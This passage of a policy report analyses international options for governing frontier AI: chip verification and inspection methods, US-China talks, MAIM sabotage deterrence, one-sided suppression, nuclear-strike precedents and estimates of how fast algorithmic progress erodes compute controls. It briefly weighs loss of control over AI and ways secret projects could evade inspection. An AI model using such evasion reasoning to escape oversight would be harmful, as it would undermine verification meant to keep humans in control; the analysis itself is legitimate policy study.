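| Chips and algorithms | 15-fold | 1.5 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| Algorithms, while the agreement slows research | 1.5-fold | 10.3 years |

So a pause of several years requires an accurate count of existing chips, control over new chips and control over research. In the table, all the monitored chips belong to one project. If they were split equally among ten projects, the secret project would start much closer to each of them and could catch up sooner. In practice, though, the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, few of whom could build a frontier model.

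#### Publishing the research or hiding it

Plan A slows algorithmic research but makes the results public. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another, and to have Chinese officials and scientists work inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the secret method, and each could run it without the other knowing.

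Publication reduces the advantage of a secret government project, because outsiders know much of what it knows. But it also gives small groups the same knowledge. How much they could do with it depends on whether new methods need large clusters. A third commenter guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is in line with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, though those covered only some methods. If most progress depends on scale, publishing is fairly safe as long as the chip accounting works.

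#### Who decides, and who gains

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes Plan A's openness but calls the plan only half a deal, because it has no procedures for making decisions. Someone would have to judge when the models have reached the level at which to pause and when the pause can end. America and China would probably disagree about both if one of them were ahead at the time.

Friedman objects that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. These terms might persuade Beijing to sign, but Washington is most likely to reject them. The plan's supporters could answer that a slower race is worth more to America than its present lead of several months. But a government that shares its algorithms before the inspections work has nothing left to trade if they fail. It would be safer to release the algorithms in stages, as each side passes its inspections.

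| | Aschenbrenner's offer | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build frontier AI | America and close allies | Nobody, until it is safe | America and China, at an agreed pace |
| What the others get | Peaceful uses of the leaders' AI | Existing models, small training runs, security | Published research |
| How others check compliance | Largely left open | Chip tracking, monitored sites, interviews, national intelligence | Chip tracking and audited data centres |
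| If China refuses | The coalition builds superintelligence without it | No effective halt | The race continues |
| If a smaller state refuses | It loses the benefits | Sanctions, then disruption of its project | Presumably, it loses its supply of chips |

### Finding out what a chip is doing

Both chip-based designs need inspectors to tell permitted work from forbidden work without seeing commercial or military secrets. One clue is communication between chips, because thousands of chips training a single model constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas a small group can serve a finished model on its own. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups. This distinction has become less reliable because chips doing reinforcement learning spend much of their time writing answers, which looks like serving customers.

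Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the work. A device called a network tap records the data going in and out of a group of chips. The operator declares which model it was running, and an inspector reruns that model on a trusted computer with some of the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the chips were doing something else. If 1% of the recorded work was forbidden, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

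Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Even if the pilot succeeds, the method would have to scale from the few dozen chips in a rack to the hundreds of thousands in a frontier data centre, so Plan A's one or two years for development look optimistic. The method also can't detect a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which was the problem in Iraq, so Amodo wants to combine it with intelligence work, audits and whistleblowers.

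### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The two governments are discussing much less than any of the three designs would involve. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and officials held the first round in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

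On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

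Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share with each other. He suggested starting with AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. Such reports would also help with a later agreement, since governments that can't learn about accidents in their own laboratories are unlikely to detect secret projects there.

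Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

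Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to limit his own country's frontier projects. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Trump said after the summit that both sides wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and the race. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

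## Suppressing rival projects by sabotage or force

A government that can't get its rival to accept limits on AI can try to stop the rival's projects itself. It might secretly interfere with the rival's software or equipment, or openly attack its data centres. It might also build AI so superior that it can enforce a ban on everyone else developing the technology. A state that is behind in AI can still use sabotage and missiles, but only one that is far ahead could enforce such a ban.

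In one-sided suppression, a leader stops all other projects and continues its own. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each side can wreck the other's project, and supporters hope that fear of this will restrain both.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the danger that a monopoly on superintelligence would pose to everyone else. Its owner could develop new weapons much faster than any rival, and some of them might make nuclear deterrence useless. Promises of good behaviour would reassure nobody, because no one could enforce them afterwards. Even allies would have reason to worry that the owner might lose control of the system.

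The argument's next claim is that rivals would see the project coming. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, and that most laboratories guard their secrets badly. They expect the most dangerous stage to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They think this stage would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for other states to notice and react.

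Rivals could also do serious damage without losing much themselves. Data centres are hard to put underground, and powerful states could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to protect itself against every kind of attack would fall behind its competitors. An attacker could start with small, covert interference and move to more destructive methods if the project continued, a sequence known as an escalation ladder.

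A government that expects rivals to respond with sabotage or force has little reason to attempt a monopoly on advanced AI. It might still develop AI, but slowly and openly enough that rivals don't feel forced to act. To make this arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the escalation ladder in advance, let rivals see into their data centres, and build the centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

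The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to wreck a rival's project before it is finished, not to retaliate for an attack. The saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can rely on inspections.

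Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast that states will behave like this from the recommendation that they should. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He takes the case in which America leads and China is the potential saboteur, and gives each step a probability:

- 70% that China would expect an American monopoly to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months
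- 60% that America would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight. But it shows that someone can find each step more likely than not and still think the whole argument will probably fail.

### Whether rivals would fear a monopoly

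The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a monopoly would be worth so much. In an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state confidence that it could destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The enemy can move its launchers, use decoys and keep its control systems off every network, and the attacker can't rehearse the operation. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

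If he is right, America could have far better AI than China and still be unable to conquer China or dictate to it on vital matters, so China would have much less reason to risk war over an American data centre. Lonergan (2025) is similarly sceptical in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* and cites the MAIM paper as an example of hype about military AI.

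In an essay for the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller in effect replies that a leader can start a war over a false belief. He argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Fearon's argument would prevent an attack on data centres only if the Chinese leadership also accepted it, and a government that has just watched a rival make several unexpected advances might not be convinced.

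China may also think that it can keep up. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. Much depends on how fast a recursion would go and whether a shortage of chips would limit it, and nobody has observed one. Mueller adds that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, planning to steal the results and use them more effectively. A government with that plan would want American laboratories to keep working.

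Russia has less to lose from sabotage because it has little frontier AI to protect and no realistic prospect of catching up. Delaney sees it as a possible attacker for this reason, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. MAIM would then be less mutual, since America and China would have no Russian project of comparable value to threaten in return.

### Seeing a project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether spies can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and ways of using data, which satellites can't see. The essay cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American policymakers and many of the country's leading developers in January 2025, even though they had reason to follow Chinese AI closely.

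An American spy service might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a superintelligence project, leading America to attack without cause. It might also miss a real project that uses a new method, so that America does nothing until too late. A government that acts on weaker evidence will tend to miss fewer real projects but attack more harmless ones. Since it may believe that missing one real project would be fatal, it will be tempted to accept many false alarms.

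Spying can also make the rival more suspicious. An agent who reports on a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, as AI Frontiers points out, and the laboratory cannot tell which he came for. If it tightens security, the other side sees less and has more reason to fear the worst. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, considers this long period of uncertainty more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. She suggests that a quick, open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is also dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

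#### Where to draw the line

Even if spies see everything, they still have to decide when to recommend an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late that any mistake could be irreversible. Laboratories also approach it gradually. If AI systems do 30% of the research this year, 45% next year and 60% the year after, no single increase looks serious enough to justify bombing a data centre.

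Drawing the line earlier would give more time, but a general improvement in programming also helps with AI research, so officials can't easily forbid one and allow the other. A foreign government also has to judge a new model's abilities from outside, when even its developers can't reliably predict them and often improve the model considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid. Small acts of sabotage can also warn a laboratory that it is going too far. Both inexact lines and warnings work better when everyone can see an act's effects. Everyone would notice a blackout across several states, but a laboratory may not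 know how its research looks to Chinese intelligence, and minor sabotage may look like an ordinary fault.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they no longer have to rely on spies. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already detect a forbidden project, which is what the inspections are for. A state could threaten something easier to find, such as a rival's ordinary data centres or factories, but that would be blackmail on a scale likely to provoke the war it was meant to prevent. MIRI would therefore set the threshold for intervention much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. Such a regime would also stop many harmless uses of AI.

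### Doing damage that lasts

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model along the way, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. It is also hard to attack enough of the hardware, since a large developer's chips are in many places and often differ in type. MIRI reports that players in two simulated AI races often used covert sabotage against each other, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. The report's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether.

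The earlier formula for the lead shows how much of a rival's computing power an attacker would have to destroy. It again assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and that the rival adds chips at its old rate after the attack.

| Share of the rival's chips destroyed | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 11% | About two weeks |
| 50% | 3 months |
| 74% | 6 months |
| 90% | 10 months |

An attacker would thus have to destroy about three-quarters of the chips to cause the six-month delay in Delaney's definition. The delay would be shorter if the rival could replace its chips quickly, and the gap would keep widening if export controls prevented it from doing so. The estimate leaves out damage to power supplies and chip factories, which might take longer to repair than the data centres.

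Slowing AI development is enough for some purposes. If two countries sabotage each other's projects equally, safety researchers and defenders get more time before the next generation of models, but a government that wants to stay ahead gains no advantage.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even if sabotage worked perfectly, a state would lose its project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can still influence how a rival builds its AI. If only recursion triggers an attack, a laboratory that avoids recursion can keep its data centres and customers. A rival that insists on recursion has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research and makes its intentions obvious. This is a good answer for a state that believes it can prosper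 without superintelligence, but a weaker one for a state that expects someone else to build superintelligence anyway, since that state has little to gain by holding back.

Delaney notes that MAIM depends on rivals being able to watch and sabotage each other's projects, so a government that prefers MAIM to a race would avoid SL5, the strongest level of security. If the United States adopted SL5 to protect its lead, covert sabotage would be harder for China, which might then rely more on missiles. Few companies would volunteer to leave their most valuable asset exposed, and Mueller points out that keeping America's AI industry vulnerable would be hard anyway, because it belongs to several private companies and has considerable spare capacity.

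### Escalation

The victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, so Mueller considers threats of retaliation weak against an attacker who expects to remain hidden. But he notes that an attack small enough to hide will probably do limited damage. Destroying three-quarters of a country's AI chips would require something closer to a military campaign, which nobody could carry out anonymously. Most attacks that could change the course of the race could therefore also start a war.

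The threat of retaliation against its own AI projects might not deter an attacker. A state that is losing the race might willingly lose its weaker project if it could destroy the leader's best one. To deter such a state, the leader has to credibly threaten something the attacker values more, perhaps its military bases or its economy. A state that threatens sabotage under MAIM faces a similar problem. MIRI argues that if damage to data centres only delays a project, a threat strong enough to deter a determined government would have to extend beyond AI, with a much greater risk of escalation.

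Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard such threats as self-defence and think that states could treat a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Mueller explains that under international law a state may be within its rights to strike first when an attack on it is imminent, but a war to prevent a future threat is usually illegal. A laboratory that might produce superintelligence in two years is at most a future threat, so a war to stop it would usually be illegal.

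MAIM's proponents have a stronger reply to general worries about escalation. They say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a theory of it. An agreed ladder of responses would at least give governments options other than immediate war. But officials who have prepared plans for sabotage and told one another that it is legitimate may carry them out sooner. Neither side has evidence on which effect would be larger.

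RAND researchers have proposed making attacks on AI projects less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to recover from an attack, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience depends on those assurances because, although spare data centres threaten nobody directly, a more resilient American project would persuade China to strike earlier or harder if China believed that an American monopoly would destroy it.

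Mueller finds no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than it has in others. Leaders have mostly avoided large wars between great powers because the damage would so obviously be severe. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which look safe to the person who orders them but can escalate.

### A leader that stops everyone else

Under one-sided suppression, the leader seeks a decisive advantage over everyone else instead of accepting a balance of threats. Barnett and Scher base their US National Project on ideas from Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The American government would have to stay ahead of every other country, keep its models from terrorists, avoid losing control of them, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage. It would also have to avoid a war before then and a domestic power grab afterwards. Failure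 at any of these tasks could be catastrophic.

The two researchers rate the main risks of each course as follows. They use "harmful lock-in" to mean that bad conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Risk | US National Project | Threat of Sabotage | Agreed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | High | Medium | Low |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | Low | Low |
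| War between great powers | High | High | Low |
| Harmful lock-in | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. The ratings also assume that each course gets started, and Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to bring about. Still, the project's poor ratings are understandable, because it has to move fast to stay ahead, which leaves less time for safety, and it gives a small group control over the most powerful technology in the world. Its main advantages are that one organisation can apply safeguards everywhere and that few others get hold of the models.

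The AI Futures Project's Plan B, which it also calls "burn the lead", uses suppression to gain time for safety research. According to Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the US government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it can still control, and use the lead to have that AI work on alignment. Meanwhile, it would cooperate with willing projects and sabotage the others, including Chinese ones, to extend the lead.

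Marsh wrote this as a guest, though he says most of the organisation's staff tentatively agree with him. He is not enthusiastic about the plan. He thinks sabotage would gain much less time than an agreement and could plausibly lead to a third world war. He also can't see a good way for the race to end. America might impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that nobody fully trusts. China might anticipate either outcome and escalate. The two countries might still make a deal, but by then both would have spent years producing chips amid mutual hostility, and inspectors would have far more hidden computing power to look for.

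Preparing for sabotage could help bring about an agreement, because China would have more to gain from a deal if the alternative were an American campaign against its data centres. Marsh considers this argument but is wary of it. The same preparations would also make racing more attractive to Washington and confirm Beijing's fears about American intentions. A government that threatens sabotage to get a deal therefore has to convince its rival that it would stop if the rival accepted, which is difficult once the sabotage has begun.

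Any plan for one-sided suppression also has to deal with Fearon's argument that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, America could lead by several years and still be unable to force China to close its laboratories, since China could answer an ultimatum with a nuclear threat. If he is wrong, and a large enough lead would let America disarm China, the Chinese government has a strong reason to attack before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because they expect rivals to discover and sabotage it.

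The country leading the AI race might also be the one to strike first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others. The generals of a country that had just won the race would know they had only a short time to stop its rivals from catching up.

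### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have repeatedly attacked other countries' nuclear programmes, which gives some idea of how long force can delay a determined government.

| Attack | Estimated delay | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No agreed figure; Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later | A larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
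| Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's centrifuges, discovered in 2010 | 18 months to two years according to American officials; much less according to some outside experts | New centrifuges and more enrichment |
| Israeli and American bombing of Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | Missile attacks and an end to most cooperation with inspectors |

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, because it feared the reactor would produce plutonium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a determined weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. Inspectors discovered this programme, a secret enrichment effort, after the Gulf War. No one can reliably estimate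 how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, if it did at all, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. MIRI estimates that it damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, noting that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period. Iran also learned to look for such attacks, so the same method would have been harder to use again.

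In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. American aircraft then struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Before the war the agency had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, but after the strikes inspectors could no longer confirm where it was.

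Force sometimes achieves a lasting result. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later, so it was a much weaker opponent than Iraq or Iran, let alone China.

#### What carries over to AI

In all three cases in the table, the programme's scientists mostly kept their knowledge and the government kept or strengthened its motive. The same would be true if an AI laboratory lost its data centres. Any copies of its model weights stored elsewhere would also survive, as Iran's uranium may have done. After an attack, a government would probably hide its next project better and refuse inspections, so the attacker would know less when deciding whether to strike again.

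An AI project is easier to attack than Fordow in some respects, because large data centres are hard to hide. How long an attack would delay the project depends largely on who controls the supply of new chips. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but Chinese factories make few advanced chips, so China would take a long time to replace a large number of Nvidia chips. American companies could order replacements from TSMC as long as its factories in Taiwan kept working. The same strike would therefore delay China longer than America, which makes sabotage more useful to the leading country and MAIM less balanced than "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests.

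A delay of a year or two would also matter more in AI than it did in Iran. The measured American lead over China is only about seven months, so a strike that stopped Chinese progress for 18 months would more than triple it, provided that American laboratories kept working. They might not, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate. This is the largest difference from the nuclear cases, since Iraq, Iran and Syria had none.

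The closest historical parallel may be the attack on China's nuclear facilities that the United States considered in the early 1960s but never carried out. American officials studied ways to destroy the facilities before China had a bomb, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather accept a Chinese test than attack without provocation, and China exploded its first bomb a month later.

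## Estimating how long the denial lasts

China tested its first nuclear bomb nineteen years after the United States. A government that denies a rival an AI capability will probably delay that rival for much less time, because the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year even if the controls stay as strict.

### Why each form of denial weakens

The cost of training a program to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

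Better algorithms and data account for part of this fall, and cheaper chips account for the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 1.4 times a year. Export controls on chips weaken as the rival needs less compute and can afford more of it. The rival's own chip factories weaken them further, although Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

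Controls on chipmaking equipment probably last longer than secrecy about training methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A better training method can leak to a competitor within weeks, so leading companies now publish less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

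### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. If that amount falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

That rate of three times a year comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects several between three and four times a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

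Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at six. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that, for models built to the same recipe,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But this factor depends heavily on k. It is four using the Llama 2 models alone and twenty using the Llama 3.1 models alone, and the whole range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

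The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he identified the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The individual results ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and he treats none of them as precise.

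| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Capability of leading models, mostly from pre-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Catching up with scores already reached, 2023 to 2025 |

The estimates differ partly because Scher measured how quickly followers can repeat a result, while the two papers led by Ho try to measure how fast the best algorithms improve. A follower knows that the goal is possible and often has a stronger model to learn from. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to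 train. Scher's figure also includes post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions), which the 2024 paper left out.

One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, made later models look efficient. Scher removed both and still got 16× and 44× per year. The reader also argued that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save on training but cost more to run. These objections are stronger, because a rival wants the capability itself and has to pay to run it. Even so, the reader thought 3× per year was too low for catching up, and their forecast for one score implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall thirteenfold in a year.

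Ho's own guess in the newsletter is about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. A government estimating when a rival will reach a known capability should use the catch-up rate. It should lower that rate if it can stop the rival from copying the leader's models, because some of the speed Scher measured probably came from copying.

### A rival with one hundredth of the compute

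Suppose controls hold a rival to one hundredth of the compute that first produced some capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, after t years it has fallen by a^t. The rival can train the model once a^t = 100, so

waiting time in years = ln 100 / ln a

The table also shows what happens if other things change. The arithmetic is this report's own.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithms only | Chips also get 1.3 times cheaper each year | Rival's compute also doubles each year | Rival gets only half the progress |
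|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |

Cheaper chips help a rival only if its computing power is limited by its budget rather than by inspectors or export officials. The column for doubling compute better fits a country that builds its own supply of chips.

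In the last column, the leader permanently keeps half of its algorithmic progress secret. When the leader's algorithms become six times as efficient, the rival's become only about 2.4 times as efficient, because 2.4 × 2.4 is roughly six. This doubles the wait, but the assumption is optimistic because the rival will eventually discover or steal many of the methods. If secrecy instead delays every method by six months, the wait grows by six months. If the rival steals the weights, it doesn't need a training run, so the wait ends.

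Further restrictions on chips add less time when algorithms improve faster. For example, a government could also tighten the cap from one hundredth to one thousandth, which would increase the figures in the first column by half. This would add about two years at threefold progress, but less than seven months at sixtyfold progress.

A rival can make up for some of its missing chips by training for longer. Suppose the original run took three months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a rival that trains for about eleven months finishes roughly half a year sooner than one that waits until a three-month run is enough. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the longer run gains nothing, because the rival would finish at least as soon by waiting for better algorithms.

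The waits could be longer than the table shows, because small developers may benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that save more compute in larger runs. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

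But Gundlach and colleagues had little compute. Their experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large. Ho also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, which might help a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If so, a cap would hold for less time than this evidence suggests.

### Falling behind while catching up

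A rival can eventually reach all of the leader's current capabilities and still fall further behind. Pilz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. The leader's next model also improves because of the performance effect, which is the increase in performance available for a given budget.

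If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the capped rival reaches the original capability after 2.6 years. By then, the leader's algorithms have also become 100 times as efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold annual growth as the recent trend in training compute for the largest models. If the leader has kept up with that trend, it has more than 60 times as much training compute as it started with, and its effective compute has grown about 6,000-fold. The rival has just gained the capability that the controls were meant to deny it, but it now has about one six-thousandth of the leader's compute, down from a hundredth at the start.

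The controls are working better than ever for a government with what Toner calls a frontier target, but they no longer work for one that wanted to keep this particular capability out of reach.

The leader's advantage can also stop mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth having. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, the access effect lets everyone else catch up. Some military uses may have such a ceiling, since a program that identifies tanks in satellite photographs might become good enough for any practical purpose. But in a direct contest such as trading shares, a slightly better system can keep winning.

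A leader could use its better models to protect people from those who have just caught up. Pilz and colleagues think this might work in computer security, where an advanced model can find flaws before someone exploits them with a weaker one. They are less hopeful about biology, because even an excellent model may not find a cure for a disease that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

### When AI does the research

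The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research. The leader has the best models and the most chips to run them on, so it would have more and better automated researchers than its rival. They would improve the leader's algorithms faster than the rival could improve its own, which would make the leader's researchers better still, so a lead that would otherwise stay the same could grow.

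Suppose the leader has 100 times the rival's effective compute, and the rival's grows fifteenfold a year. By the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into time, the lead is 20 months. If automated research makes the leader's algorithms nine times as efficient each year while the rival's improve only threefold, the lead grows to 25 months after one year and 30 after two.

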